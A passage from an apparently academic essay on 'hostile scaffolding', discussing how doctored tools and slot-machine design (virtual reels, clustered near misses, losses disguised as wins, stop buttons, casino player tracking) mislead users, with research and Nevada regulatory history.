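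In an example with higher stakes, Spurrett imagines a community that lives by raiding wrecked ships and supplies sea charts that are accurate everywhere except near its own rocks, where they show clear routes. These charts would be harder to expose than the merchant's rule, since every safe voyage elsewhere would confirm them. The example also shows that inputs and processes are not always easy to separate. On many sea charts, a straight line represents a course with a constant compass bearing, so a navigator can plan a route with a ruler. A missing rock is false information, but the omission is part of the same drawing the navigator uses to work out the course.

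### The argument from cuckoos

Timms and Spurrett's case for deep hostile scaffolding begins with biology. An organism's phenotype is the set of effects that its genes have on its body and behaviour. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Richard Dawkins argued that these effects can extend beyond the body. If genes influence how beavers build dams, and the dams help those genes to spread, then the dams are part of the beavers' phenotype. Similarly, one animal's behaviour can be part of another's phenotype. A cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest throws out the warblers' eggs and young, and the warblers then feed it. This feeding helps to spread the cuckoo's genes but not the warblers', so Dawkins counts it as part of the cuckoo's phenotype.

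Cuckoo chicks get their hosts to feed them by exaggerating the signals the hosts respond to, which differ between species. Timms and Spurrett describe experiments in which reed warblers in England brought more food to their own chicks when researchers played recordings of a cuckoo chick's calls, but not when researchers dyed the warbler chicks' mouths orange. In Spain, where cuckoo chicks have orange mouths, rufous bush chats did bring more food to their own chicks after researchers dyed the chicks' mouths orange.

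Dawkins considers two ways one organism can control another's behaviour. A cuckoo chick is outside its host's body, so it has to work through the host's eyes and ears. A parasite inside the body can act on the nervous system directly, as a drug does. Timms and Spurrett's example of control from within is a virus that infects gypsy moth caterpillars. Healthy caterpillars hide in the bark or climb down to the soil, but infected ones climb up the tree, where they die and liquefy, releasing the virus. Both kinds of control act on the animal's own nervous system, where Dawkins assumes all of the animal's processing happens.

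Timms and Spurrett question that assumption by appealing to extended functionalism. Functionalists hold that what makes something a belief or a calculation is what it does, meaning how it responds to inputs, affects behaviour and interacts with other mental states. What it is made of does not matter, so a machine could have beliefs too. Extended functionalists add that its location does not matter either. Spurrett points out that Dawkins reasons in this way about bodies. A gene can help a male bird to attract females by giving him a blue tail feather or by causing him to paint his bower with crushed berries, and Dawkins regards the two as equivalent. Applying the same reasoning to thinking reveals a third route. The argument can be set out as follows:

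1. One agent can gain by changing what another agent does.
2. What an agent does depends partly on how it processes information.
3. Some agents do part of this processing in structures outside their bodies.
4. Other agents can sometimes alter those structures.
5. Altering one stage of a process can change its result.
6. Therefore, one agent can sometimes control another for its own gain by altering processing that happens outside the other's body.

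Most of these premises are hard to dispute, and the slide rule is enough to establish the fourth. The third is the controversial one, because critics of extended cognition deny that anything outside the body is part of an agent's own processing. The conclusion is also modest, since it is only that a third route is possible. Spurrett goes further and predicts that any form of manipulation that benefits the manipulator on balance will probably occur, provided that natural selection, or some human equivalent such as commercial research, can produce it. Whether such exploitation does benefit the manipulator on balance is a separate question.

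Timms and Spurrett admit that they have no plausible example of deep hostile scaffolding among non-human animals. They suggest that a creature that laid false scent trails to lead ants to their deaths would qualify, if scent trails count as deep. Spurrett also gives an invented example, in which reed warblers put a marker in the nest after each feeding trip and stop feeding for the day when there are three. A cuckoo chick could then get extra meals by throwing out a marker now and then.

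Spiders come closest to a real case. A web's threads carry vibrations that indicate where something has landed and how large it is. The spider adjusts the tension of the threads, which affects how much attention it pays to each part of the web. Some biologists therefore consider the web part of the spider's cognitive equipment. Certain jumping spiders hunt web-building spiders by plucking their webs, using some vibrations to provoke a small spider to attack and different ones to bring a large spider over to investigate. Other hunters advance when wind shakes the web, so that the owner doesn't notice them.

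These hunters seem to use Dawkins's first route, because they send false signals through a web that still works normally. A hunter that secretly retuned the threads, so that the web misled its owner about real prey, would be using the third route, but Spurrett offers this only as a possibility. Few animals rely on outside structures for much of their processing, so the lack of animal cases does not refute the argument. But without such cases, the evidence for deep hostile scaffolding has to come from humans, such as gambling machines whose spinning reels give players a false picture of the odds.

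### Why users seldom notice

Checking a tool thoroughly means redoing the work it was meant to save. A customer who multiplied every price on paper would have no use for the merchant's slide rule. A rough estimate or a check of a few answers would expose a large enough error, but people rarely do either.

LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019), in *When calculators lie*, tested this with an on-screen calculator that sometimes gave wrong answers. In their first study, 120 students worked through six problems, and the calculator added 15% to the answers to the third and fifth. It showed 60 instead of 52 for 1,994 minus 1,942, and 648 instead of 563.83 for 6,766 divided by 12. Re-entering the calculation produced the same error. Students counted as suspicious if they entered the calculation at least twice or gave the right answer despite the calculator. Of those who used the calculator for the subtraction,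 21% were suspicious, compared with 7% of those who used it for the division. Only four of the 120 mentioned any suspicion when asked for comments at the end.

The errors had to be very large before many students noticed them. In pilot tests, adding 30%, 60% or 90% to the answers made little difference to how many students became suspicious. With 120% added, 61% of calculator users were suspicious of the subtraction, but only 15% of the division. Students were more likely to notice the larger errors when the problems described everyday situations. In that version, the subtraction problem asked for the age in 1994 of a grandmother born in 1942, so an answer of 114 was clearly wrong. Students with better mathematical understanding also noticed more often, although they used the calculator just as much as the others. When the researchers offered high scorers a chance to win a $5 gift card, students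 did better on the mathematics questions overall but were no more suspicious of the calculator.

Like the students at Waterloo, these students had very little at stake. But most people spending their own money would probably also miss the doctored slide rule's 2% error, because an error that small never produces an absurd answer. The study also suggests that the best protection is knowledge that does not come from the tool, such as a rough idea of how old grandmothers are.

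People who rely on a tool may lose some of this knowledge or never acquire it. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a taxi driver who has learned a city entirely through a navigation app. She is good at her job but could hardly find her way without the app. If it began to send her on slightly longer routes past businesses that had paid for the traffic, she would have little basis for noticing.

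Risko and colleagues suggest a further reason why people miss such changes. People who have offloaded information expect to remember it poorly, so when an entry looks unfamiliar, they can easily conclude that they have forgotten it. In one experiment, the researchers added the extra word either at the start of a list, where people usually remember words better, or in the middle. Students' average confidence that they had heard the word was 46% when it came first and 79% when it was in the middle. They doubted the file more when they had a memory to compare it with. Slide rule users usually have no such memory, because they never knew the answer.

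People are easier to manipulate through a tool they trust. They trust a tool more after it has worked well many times, which is sensible as long as nobody has changed it since. Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing the Perceived Reliability of an External Memory Store Reduces Susceptibility*, found that people are harder to mislead through a memory store if they think it is less reliable. Someone who wants to exploit a tool therefore has good reason to make it reliable at first, or to choose one that people already trust.

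The merchant has to print the fault before handing over the slide rule, whereas a software company can alter a product after its users have come to rely on it. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, also note that many digital tools are very easy to use but reveal almost nothing about how they work or what their makers want. But they argue against banning all changes that users haven't agreed to. Suppose, for example, that a company discovers its app has been giving users wrong facts about women's basketball. Correcting the fault changes what users will believe, but they would surely want the correction. The same access lets a company repair a tool or exploit its users, and the two can look alike from the outside.

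### Is it only deception?

The merchant's trick could also be described as simple deception. By handing over the slide rule, the merchant implies that it works, and the customer believes this and overpays. Timms and Spurrett similarly concede that in shallow cases, calling manipulation by cues "hostile scaffolding" merely renames something that existing accounts of mimicry cover well. They claim to add something new only where the scaffolding is deep.

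The merchant has deceived the customer, but calling this deception doesn't explain much of what makes the slide rule effective. Someone who lies about prices has to make up a lie for each item. With the doctored rule, a single false belief, that the rule is accurate, leads to false answers to questions nobody has asked yet. Clowes and colleagues describe the philosopher J. Adam Carter's distinction between manipulation that plants new beliefs and manipulation that erases old ones. The merchant does neither directly. The customer's beliefs about the price and number of planks stay the same, and the merchant interferes with how the customer calculates a total from them.

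Exposing the deception may not free the customer either. If he can't multiply without the slide rule, and learns that it is wrong but not by how much, he will stop believing its answers but still can't find the right ones. Scaffolding that works on feelings may not involve a false belief at all. Smokers, for example, can know exactly how a cigarette works and still find it hard to stop.

The idea of deep hostile scaffolding adds little to the moral case against the merchant, who has cheated the customer however we describe what happened. It is more useful for working out how far the harm spreads and how it could be detected. A customer can detect a false price by comparing it with other prices, but has to test a slide rule to find out that it is false.

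A more serious objection is that the third route may just be an elaborate case of Dawkins's first. The customer reads the false figure, 8.16, on the doctored slide rule, so the falsehood enters through the eyes, just as the cuckoo's call enters through the warbler's ears. Whether the objection holds depends on where the customer's calculation takes place. If the slide rule carries out part of it, the merchant has interfered with the calculation before its result reaches the customer's eyes. If all of the customer's thinking happens inside the head, the slide rule's answer is just another false input.

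### If the critics of extended cognition are right

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa defend the view that thinking happens inside the head. They argue that Otto's notebook can support thinking without being part of it, and the same applies to a slide rule. They also think that genuine mental states have meaning in their own right, whereas the marks on a slide rule stand for numbers only by convention. In *Neuro-ProsthEthics*, Heinrichs, Beck and Friedrich describe another of Adams and Aizawa's objections, known as cognitive bloat. If every tool that helps with thinking were part of the mind, the mind would include so much that the concept would be useless. Defenders of the extended mind answer with tests such as those Clark and Chalmers drew from Otto's case.

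Robert Rupert offers an alternative called embedded cognition. On this view, thinking depends heavily on outside structures but takes place inside the body. He argues that this explains the same facts without changing our idea of the mind so drastically. He also points out that memory in the head behaves quite differently from notes on paper, which is a problem for anyone who says the two do the same job.

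In the dissertation, Timms accepts that such differences matter and concludes that extended functionalism is not enough to explain deep scaffolding, because it doesn't account for the differences between what happens inside and outside the head. Timms relies instead on Richard Menary and John Sutton's idea of complementarity, which holds that inner and outer resources can form one system because they contribute different things. A slide rule, for example, is useful because brains are bad at adding logarithms. Complementarity answers the objection that tools and brains are unlike each other, but Adams and Aizawa can still say that two unlike things may work well together without both thinking.

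Most of the argument for the third route still holds if we weaken the third premise to the claim that some agents depend on processing outside their bodies, which Adams, Aizawa and Rupert have no reason to deny. The third route then becomes a special case of the first, in which the false input comes from a device a person is using to reason. It is still worth separating from ordinary false signals because it affects many conclusions at once and is hard to check.

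Telakivi and colleagues take a similar position on agency. They say it depends on outside tools, whether those tools are part of our thinking or only influence it. They add that a tool can play a large role in someone's thinking without being part of the person as an agent. In one example, a man uses an app to plan his busy days, and it gradually takes over his decisions. They find it more natural to say that the app is suppressing his agency than that it has become part of him. If they are right, a hostile tool might do some of its user's thinking without belonging to the user in the sense that matters for responsibility.

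The choice between the two views affects who is to blame. Clowes and colleagues imagine a recruiter who relies on software that turns out to discriminate between candidates. If the software is only a tool, its developer seems mainly to blame. If it is part of the recruiter's own thinking, the biased decisions are hers, and she seems responsible for them. By the same reasoning, the wrong total from the slide rule would be the customer's own mistake. That seems wrong when someone else deliberately introduced the fault. A defender of the extended mind can avoid this conclusion by saying that the merchant tampered with the customer's thinking.

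Whether the mind extends into devices also affects people's rights. Palermos, in *Mind my extended mind*, argues that if the extended mind thesis is true, damaging a device that is closely integrated with someone's thinking could amount to assault, not just property damage. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (2024) similarly concludes that an extended account of the mind would change what a right to mental integrity protects, since some devices would count as part of the mind. If Adams, Aizawa and Rupert are right, these claims lose their main support, but the merchant would still have cheated the customer out of about £12.

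## How gambling machines misrepresent the odds

On the earliest slot machines, the reels that players watched determined the result. Timms and Spurrett describe the Liberty Bell of 1899, which took nickels and had three reels that spun when the player pulled a handle. Each reel carried five symbols and could stop at a symbol or between two of them. A brake stopped the reels one at a time, and three bells paid ten nickels. Through the window, players could see how many symbols each reel had and how far apart they were, and on a fair machine this was a reliable guide to the chances. Players who noticed how rarely a bell came round learned something about how often three would line up, without having to calculate anything. Timms and Spurrett therefore say these machines had some features of benign scaffolding.

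The visible reels also limited the prizes. If a machine has R reels with N equally likely stops each, its rarest combination comes up on average once in N^R spins. In the patent *Electronic gaming device utilizing a random number generator*, Inge Telnaes (1984) gives the example of three reels with 20 stops each, where the longest possible odds are 1 in 20³, or 1 in 8,000. A casino that paid more than 8,000 times the stake for that combination would lose money. Manufacturers could lengthen the odds by adding reels or stops, but Telnaes reports that players saw larger machines as worse bets, which Timms and Spurrett point out was correct.

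### Virtual reels

By the early 1980s, some machines used a random number generator to pick a number for each reel, and a brake stopped the reel at the matching position. The reels only displayed a result that had already been chosen. This alone did not change the odds, because the generator had exactly one number for each stop. If a reel had cherries at 2 of its 22 stops, a cherry still came up 2 times in 22, and players could learn as much about the odds from watching the reels as before.

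Telnaes's invention was to give the generator more numbers than the reel had stops. It works as follows:

1. The designer draws up a list of numbers that is longer than the reel's list of stops. The list is called a virtual reel, and each number on it is a virtual stop.
2. The designer assigns each number to one of the visible stops. Every visible stop gets at least one number, since regulators generally require that a reel can stop at every position it displays, but some stops get several.
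3. When someone plays, the generator picks one number for each reel, and every number is equally likely.
4. The machine looks up the visible stop for that number and brakes the reel there.

In the patent's example, a reel has 22 visible stops, two of which are cherries. The virtual reel has 44 numbers, and Telnaes assigns three of them to cherries. This lowers the chance of a cherry from 2 in 22 (9.1%) to 3 in 44 (6.8%) without changing how the reel looks.

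Telnaes gives several reasons for doing this. Manufacturers could offer large jackpots on a machine of ordinary size, build every model with the same reels, and make tampering harder. But he also writes that players' impressions of a machine may influence them more than published odds do, so it was important, within the law, to make a machine "perceived to present greater chances of payoff than it actually has".

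### What players see and what the odds are

Suppose a machine has three reels with 22 visible stops each, and each reel has one jackpot symbol with a blank on either side. The player wins the jackpot when all three jackpot symbols stop on the payline, the line across the middle of the window. The window also shows the stops just above and below the payline. If every stop is equally likely, the chance of the jackpot is 1 in 22³, or 1 in 10,648.

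Now suppose the designer adds virtual reels with 64 stops each. The jackpot symbol gets one virtual stop, and each of the two blanks beside it gets five. The chance of the jackpot falls to 1 in 64³, or 1 in 262,144. Whenever a reel stops on one of those two blanks, the jackpot symbol appears just above or below the line. This happens ten times as often as the symbol lands on the line, compared with twice as often on an honest reel. Slot machine designers call this technique clustering.

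| | 22 equally likely stops | 64 virtual stops with clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Jackpot symbol on the line (one reel) | 1 in 22 (4.5%) | 1 in 64 (1.6%) |
| Jackpot symbol just above or below the line (one reel) | 2 in 22 (9.1%) | 10 in 64 (15.6%) |
| Jackpot symbol anywhere in the window (one reel) | 3 in 22 (13.6%) | 11 in 64 (17.2%) |
| All three jackpot symbols in the window | about 1 in 394 | about 1 in 197 |
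| All three jackpot symbols on the line | 1 in 10,648 | 1 in 262,144 |

On the second machine, the player sees all three jackpot symbols in the window twice as often but wins the jackpot about 25 times less often. The display hides the fall in the odds and also makes the jackpot symbols look more common.

These figures are realistic. *Slot Machines* (Harrigan, 2007) cites a published design sheet for a machine with three 64-stop virtual reels and a jackpot chance of 1 in 262,144. For *PAR Sheets, probabilities, and slot machine play*, Harrigan and Dixon (2009) obtained the design sheets of four games from Ontario casinos through a freedom of information request. One game, Double Diamond Deluxe, has 22 visible and 72 virtual stops on each reel. On its first reel, a top-paying Double Diamond symbol has one virtual stop and the blanks on either side have five each, as in the example above. Its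 jackpot chance is 1 in 46,656. Another, The Phantom of the Opera, has 256 virtual stops per reel and a jackpot chance of 1 in 114,131.

Double Diamond Deluxe also "nudges" some of its reels. About a second after one of these reels stops on certain blanks, it moves one place and brings a paying symbol onto the line. The odds already include the nudge, because the virtual stop determines the reel's final position, but it may look like a stroke of luck to a player.

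Players are unlikely to discover the true odds from experience. Harrigan and Dixon timed play on machines with physical reels at about ten spins a minute. At that speed, the honest machine in the example would pay its jackpot about once in 18 hours, and the machine with virtual reels about once in 437 hours. Few people would play either long enough to tell the difference. Recording where one reel stopped on every spin for an hour would work better. The jackpot symbol should land on the line about 27 times on the honest reel but only about 9 times on the other. But someone who just watches the window will see the symbol more often on the machine with the worse jackpot odds.

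### The Nevada hearings

Nevada's regulators considered virtual reels in 1983, when the casino company Elsinore asked the State Gaming Control Board to approve them. Elsinore already had 44 nickel machines on trial at a Las Vegas casino, with 88 virtual stops on each reel and a jackpot of $2,500. According to transcripts quoted by Harrigan, Colin Foster of Casino Electronics told the board that when he saw the jackpot, he decided the casino had made a mistake. He thought no casino could afford to give away $2,500 on such a machine, so he advised his mother-in-law to play it.

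Foster described himself as a sophisticated player, but he relied on the reels to judge the odds, and they misled him. His reasoning would have been right if three reels of 22 stops had produced the result. With one jackpot combination and a nickel stake, the jackpot alone would then have cost the casino an average of 23 cents a spin. With 88 virtual stops per reel, it would have cost less than half a cent.

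Two large manufacturers objected as well. Bally's president in Nevada wrote that if a reel displayed four sevens but played as if it had one, the player was "being visually misled". A lawyer for International Game Technology (IGT) worried that jackpot symbols would appear too often above and below the line, which he called false advertising. Both companies added that they would make such machines if the board allowed them, and IGT's lawyer called the extra jackpot symbols a competitive advantage. The board approved virtual reels unanimously. One member was reassured by evidence that Elsinore's machines did not show too many jackpot symbols near the line. He also opposed telling customers the odds, because he thought it would take away the mystery.

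The main argument for virtual reels was that they allowed bigger jackpots, which many players want. That was true of Elsinore's machines, but it doesn't explain every later use. Harrigan found jackpot amounts for four machines with virtual reels, and none paid more than 1,000 credits on a one-credit bet. A machine with 10,648 equally likely outcomes could easily fund a jackpot that size, since a single jackpot outcome would account for only about 9% of the money staked. At odds of 1 in 262,144, it accounts for about 0.4%. A designer can put the difference into smaller prizes, so a machine with very long jackpot odds may still return as much money overall. But whatever the jackpot's size, the reels give a false impression of how likely it is.

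A second dispute began in 1988 over machines made by Universal. Their software first determined whether the player had won. If the player had lost, it selected which losing combination to display, often one with several high-paying symbols on the payline. According to Timms and Spurrett, Universal was taking customers from its competitors. Harrigan (2008), in *Slot Machine Structural Characteristics*, reports that in 1989 the Nevada Gaming Commission found this method unacceptable but still allowed near misses above and below the payline. The commission made Universal refit its machines, and Nevada's rules now forbid a "variable secondary decision" that affects the result a player sees.

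The hearings also revealed that other manufacturers were using clustering. One commissioner said that near misses of some kind existed in nearly every machine in Nevada's casinos, and hoped that the commission would not tinker with them. Universal's software decided the result first and then chose a losing display, whereas clustering produces near misses through a single random draw from a list weighted by the designer. Players cannot see this difference, and both methods make losses look closer to wins than chance alone would.

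Harrigan's analysis shows that designers can avoid the frequent near misses that Timms and Spurrett call an inevitable by-product of virtual reels. A designer can give each blank beside the jackpot symbol a single virtual stop and assign the extra stops to blanks elsewhere on the reel. The jackpot would be just as rare, and the symbol would appear next to the payline only twice as often as on it. Clustering the extra stops beside the jackpot symbol is therefore a separate choice that bigger jackpots can't justify, which strengthens the case that the machines are hostile.

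### Do near misses keep people playing?

The psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that almost hitting the jackpot makes people more likely to play again, at no cost to the machine's owner. In a game of skill, near misses are useful feedback. A basketball player whose shot hits the rim learns something about how to throw. A near miss on a slot machine doesn't help predict the next spin, but people may respond to it in the same way.

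*Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (Clark, Lawrence and colleagues, 2009) tested the effect of near-misses on 40 volunteers using a simplified slot machine. It had two reels with the same six pictures. Either the volunteer or the computer chose a picture on the left reel, then the right reel spun. The volunteer won 50p if the chosen picture stopped on the line, which happened on one spin in six. On two spins in six, the picture stopped one place away, which counted as a near-miss. After each spin, the volunteers rated how pleased they were and how much they wanted to continue.

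When the volunteers had chosen the picture themselves, they found near misses less pleasant than other losses but were more eager to keep playing after them. This increase came mainly from spins in which the picture passed through the line and stopped just beyond it. When the computer had chosen the picture, near misses did not make the volunteers more eager to play. The researchers then scanned the brains of 15 other volunteers during a longer version of the game. Two regions that responded to wins, the ventral striatum and the anterior insula, also responded more to near misses than to other losses. The response in the insula was stronger in volunteers who scored higher on a questionnaire about mistaken beliefs common among gamblers.

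The experiment shows that even an honest reel can have this effect, since six equally likely stops would produce the same two near misses for every win. It did not test the extra near misses that clustering adds. It measured how much people wanted to play, and people don't always act on that desire. In 2020, Stange and Dixon repeated an earlier experiment with scratch cards. According to FORRT's *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, near misses increased the urge to gamble but did not lead people to buy more cards.

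Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, reviewed experiments on how long people actually play and found only weak evidence that near misses prolong play. In one of the most cited experiments, Kassinove and Schare (2001) gave groups of players near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins, then removed both wins and near misses and waited for the players to stop. The 30% group played about 10 more spins on average, compared with about 6 and 7 in the other two groups. But the results varied so much within each group that a few persistent players could have raised the average. It is also odd that near misses would affect play most after they had been removed.

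In another well-known experiment, by Côté and colleagues (2003), people played longer if they kept seeing near misses after the wins had stopped. But in the first phase, before the wins stopped, there were 12 near misses and 9 wins, and a near miss came just before every win, so a near miss meant a 75% chance of winning on the next spin. This gave players a good reason to continue after a near miss, which is never the case on a real slot machine. Ghezzi and colleagues later ran three experiments based on earlier studies of near misses. Only one found that the rate of near misses affected how long people played, and in that experiment people played longest when the rate was 66%. A study of 36 people using real electronic roulette terminals found no effect of near misses on how long people played or how many bets they made.

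Pisklak and colleagues also ran an experiment with 296 students, who paid 5 cents a play and won 40 cents on one play in five. After 300 plays the wins stopped, and each student saw either near misses or losses that looked less like wins in their place. Of the 178 students who kept playing into this phase, those who saw near misses did not play significantly more or less than the others. The researchers also found no significant difference in two similar experiments with eight pigeons each.

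These results don't show that near misses have no effect. The students never risked their own money, and they gained 3 cents a play on average until the wins stopped, whereas real gamblers lose. A further experiment raised doubts about the method. Eight more pigeons learned that a coloured circle meant food, and they pecked at it eagerly. But once the food stopped, showing them the circle frequently didn't make them keep trying any longer than showing it rarely. If the method can't detect an effect from such a strong signal, it might miss an effect of near misses too. This weakens the negative results of Pisklak and colleagues and the value of the method in earlier studies.

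There is fairly good evidence that near misses can make people want to keep playing, but much less that they make people play for longer. Some researchers still treat the second claim as settled. *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* repeats the claim that near misses on 30% of spins increase persistence. Near misses may also affect what players believe about their results. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, a systematic review, cites two studies in which people reported more wins when they had experienced near misses. Even if this didn't directly make anyone play for longer, it would leave players basing later decisions on a false record of their results.

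### Video slots and losses disguised as wins

Video slot machines can mislead players about the odds even without a hidden virtual reel, which they don't need because their animated reels can have as many stops as the designer likes. In Lucky Larry's Lobstermania, one of the games that Harrigan and Dixon examined, a lobster on each of the first three reels starts a bonus round. The first reel has only 2 lobsters, while the second has 5 and the third has 6. A player who often sees lobsters on the second and third reels may not realise how rare they are on the first. On any one line, the bonus comes up about once in 1,729 spins.

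Ontario had approved several versions of the slot machine Lobstermania, which look identical but return between 85% and 96.2% of the money staked. Someone who bets a dollar a spin loses an average of 15 cents a spin on the worst version and 3.8 cents on the best, so ten dollars would last about 67 spins on the first and 263 on the second. A single line pays out at nearly the same rate on both, 4.9% and 5.2%, so players can't easily tell which version they have, and a casino could put both in the same row.

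Players can also bet on several lines at once, many of which zigzag across the screen. Suppose someone bets one credit on each of 20 lines and a single line pays 8 credits. The player has lost 12 credits, but the machine flashes and plays the kind of sounds it plays for a real win. Researchers call this a loss disguised as a win.

Harrigan and Dixon calculated how often a payout is smaller than the bet by going through all 259,440,000 possible results on one version of the slot machine Lobstermania. A player who bets on a single line gets some payout on 5.25% of spins. A player who bets on all 15 lines gets one on 33.52%, but 60.73% of those payouts are smaller than the total bet. About one spin in five is a loss disguised as a win, and only about one in eight returns at least the full bet. Betting on more lines makes the machine signal a win far more often, but it doesn't improve the odds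 on any line.

Dixon, Larche and colleagues (2017), in *Near-Misses and Stop Buttons in Slot Machine Play*, recorded how 132 gamblers from an Ontario casino reacted to losses disguised as wins. Their simulator, based on a commercial game, produced 35 real wins, 67 disguised losses and 148 ordinary losses in each block of 250 spins. A player who counted every celebration as a win would put the winning rate at 41%, but the real rate was 14%. The gamblers pressed the button harder after a disguised loss than after an ordinary one, and waited a different length of time before the next spin. Their skin's sweat response, a common measure of arousal, did not differ significantly between the two.

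These reactions suggest that gamblers treat disguised losses somewhat differently from ordinary ones. The experiment could not show whether disguised losses keep people playing, because everyone had to play the same number of spins. The simulator displayed both the bet and the payout, so players could compare them after every spin, but many players probably don't do this on a video slot that takes a new bet every three seconds.

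### Handles and stop buttons

Mechanical machines gave players a physical sense of setting the reels in motion. Timms and Spurrett report that manufacturers tried to preserve that feeling when the reels stopped determining the result. Bally's handles could move quickly or slowly and seemed to wind up springs inside the machine. One patent referred to the "feel and presumed control" that a handle could give. Buttons, which allow faster play, eventually replaced handles, but designers kept trying to make reels look and move like solid objects. For example, they placed transparent graphics over real spinning reels or stacked screens to suggest depth.

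Some machines also let players stop the reels by pressing a button or touching the screen. The random number generator has already determined the result by then, so stopping the reels only reveals it sooner. Harrigan and Dixon found that stopping the reels early cut the time per spin from about 3 seconds to 1.5 on the video slots they tested. A player who bets a dollar a spin on the 85% version of Lobstermania loses about $180 an hour at the normal speed, and would lose about $360 by stopping the reels early on every spin.

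Dixon and colleagues wanted to know whether regular gamblers understood that a slot machine's stop button doesn't affect the result. Each participant played 250 spins with a stop button and 250 without one. Afterwards, 13.6% agreed that using the button had made wins more likely, although signs on Ontario's machines state that it doesn't. In addition, 16% agreed that near misses reflected their skill. Both beliefs were more common among people with more severe gambling problems, but the correlations were weak, and the study can't show whether the beliefs contribute to the problems or result from them. Participants also pressed harder on the button that started each spin when they could stop the reels, which the researchers interpret as a possible sign that some were trying to time the stop.

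An earlier experiment by Ladouceur and Sévigny provides more direct evidence. According to Dixon and colleagues, most of its participants believed that the stop button influenced where the reels stopped, and people chose to play twice as many spins when they had one. Some of that increase may have come from the faster pace. In the study by Dixon and colleagues, 91 of 125 participants preferred the game without a stop button, although being told to use the button on every spin may have made it tiresome.

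Other false choices do not speed up the game. In Lobstermania's bonus round, the player touches one of three lobsters to reveal a 2, a 3 or a 4, which is the number of buoys they may then open for prizes. Each number has a one in three chance whichever lobster the player picks. The psychologist Ellen Langer found in the 1970s that people valued a raffle ticket more if they had chosen it than if they had been given it, even though they understood that the draw was random.

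### Which features count as hostile scaffolding?

Gamblers need to judge their chances of winning to decide sensibly whether to keep playing. Virtual reels are the strongest candidate for hostile scaffolding of that judgment. Players judge the odds from the visible reels, as Foster did and as Telnaes assumed they would. But a designer has assigned every virtual stop, and the visible reels lead players to overestimate their chance of the jackpot. The manufacturer and the casino stand to gain if players gamble more as a result.

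Timms and Spurrett consider virtual reels a deep case of hostile scaffolding. The visible reels, like a slide rule, have a physical structure that seems to preserve mathematical relationships, and players trust it to do so. But a slide rule's user reads the answer directly from it, whereas players have to estimate the odds from what the reels show. In this respect the reels are more like the raiders' sea chart in Spurrett's example, which the navigator still has to interpret. Virtual reels therefore seem shallower than the doctored slide rule, though they are deeper than a single misleading cue, because they misrepresent how likely every symbol is and not just one result.

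A near miss by itself is a shallow cue, even when clustering has produced it. Losses disguised as wins combine deep scaffolding with a shallow cue. Few players could check 15 zigzag lines in three seconds, so they depend on the machine to add up their winnings. This is the deep scaffolding, and the total is correct. The hostile part is the shallow cue, a celebration that misrepresents what the total means. Stop buttons and false choices are harder to call scaffolding at all, since they only help the player play faster. It is simpler to say that they encourage a false belief about control.

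A display that makes a jackpot look 25 times as likely as it is clearly works against the player's local interest in judging the odds correctly. It is harder to show how much money or time players lose because of it. That would require an experiment in which gamblers used their own money on two machines with the same prizes and true odds, only one of which displayed the odds accurately. None of the experiments described here did this.

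The manufacturers' behaviour is some evidence that the misleading displays worked. IGT's lawyer expected extra jackpot symbols to attract customers, and Universal's near misses seem to have done so. But gamblers may have switched to a more exciting machine without gambling more in total. Harrigan and Dixon also cite an estimate that about 60% of Ontario's slot machine revenue came from problem gamblers. We can't tell from this estimate how much of the harm to these gamblers is due to misleading reels rather than the speed of play or casinos' efforts to keep people at the machines.

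## How casinos postpone the decision to stop

Even someone who knew a slot machine's true odds would have to keep deciding whether to play on. Timms and Spurrett's second gambling case is about this decision, where the player's interests and the casino's can diverge. They don't assume that gamblers think carefully about stopping. One player may add up the evening's losses, while another just feels that it's time to go.

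### What another half hour is worth

A simple formula gives a casino's average revenue from one player:

revenue = stake × house edge × plays per hour × hours

The house edge is the average share of each stake that the casino keeps. Someone who makes 600 bets of $1 an hour at an 8% edge loses an average of $48 an hour ($1 × 0.08 × 600). A single hour can go very differently, but the average over thousands of players is predictable.

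Suppose this player is about to leave, and a $5 voucher persuades them to stay for another thirty minutes. The casino earns another $24 on average, so it recovers the $5 in just over six minutes and ends up $19 ahead. But it wastes the $5 if the player leaves anyway or was already going to stay. The casino breaks even when about one voucher in five persuades a player to stay the extra half hour (5 ÷ 24 is about 21%), so it gains a lot from knowing who is about to leave.

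How much a player loses depends on the speed of play as well as its length. The anthropologist Natasha Schüll told Selinger, in *Inside the casino, the house is always watching*, that players sometimes press the button more than 1,200 times an hour. At that rate the same $1 bet costs $96 an hour. Timms and Spurrett report that casinos and machine designers try to increase both the rate of play and "time on device", the industry's measure of how long a player stays at a machine.

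### Predicting when a player will leave

Casinos began tracking players in 1985, copying the loyalty schemes of airlines and banks. Players collected a notch on a card for each jackpot and exchanged the notches for rewards. Modern systems record the value of every bet, wins and losses, how fast the player presses the button, when they take breaks, and what they eat and drink. Schüll reported in *The Touch-point Collective* (2012) that nearly 70% of US casino customers gambled with such cards. The casino chain Harrah's pooled records from its properties across the country and divided its customers into ninety groups, each with its own marketing.

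In 2005 Harrah's devised a way to use these records while a customer was still playing. The casino recorded the player's bets and pauses, and software compared them with the player's history to estimate how much the player could lose, and over how long, before quitting. Shortly before the player reached this "pain point", the casino sent an employee called a Luck Ambassador with a voucher for more gambling, a meal or a show. The casino also recorded what the player did after that, which could improve its next prediction.

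The scheme backfired because players disliked the interruption, especially those worth most to the casino. Schüll told Selinger that they also resented having to visit a kiosk to claim the bonus. Timms's dissertation repeats a story from a Harrah's consultant about a woman so frustrated that she put five dollars of her own into the machine to make the staff go away.

Casinos then moved the offers onto the machines. The manufacturer IGT sold a system that could display an offer and add credits at the moment a player reached the predicted limit. Spurrett quotes marketing in which another company, Acres Manufacturing, tells casinos they can "send rewards in the midst of a losing streak" and change the credits on any game at any time. Players often can't cash these credits in directly, so they have to gamble them.

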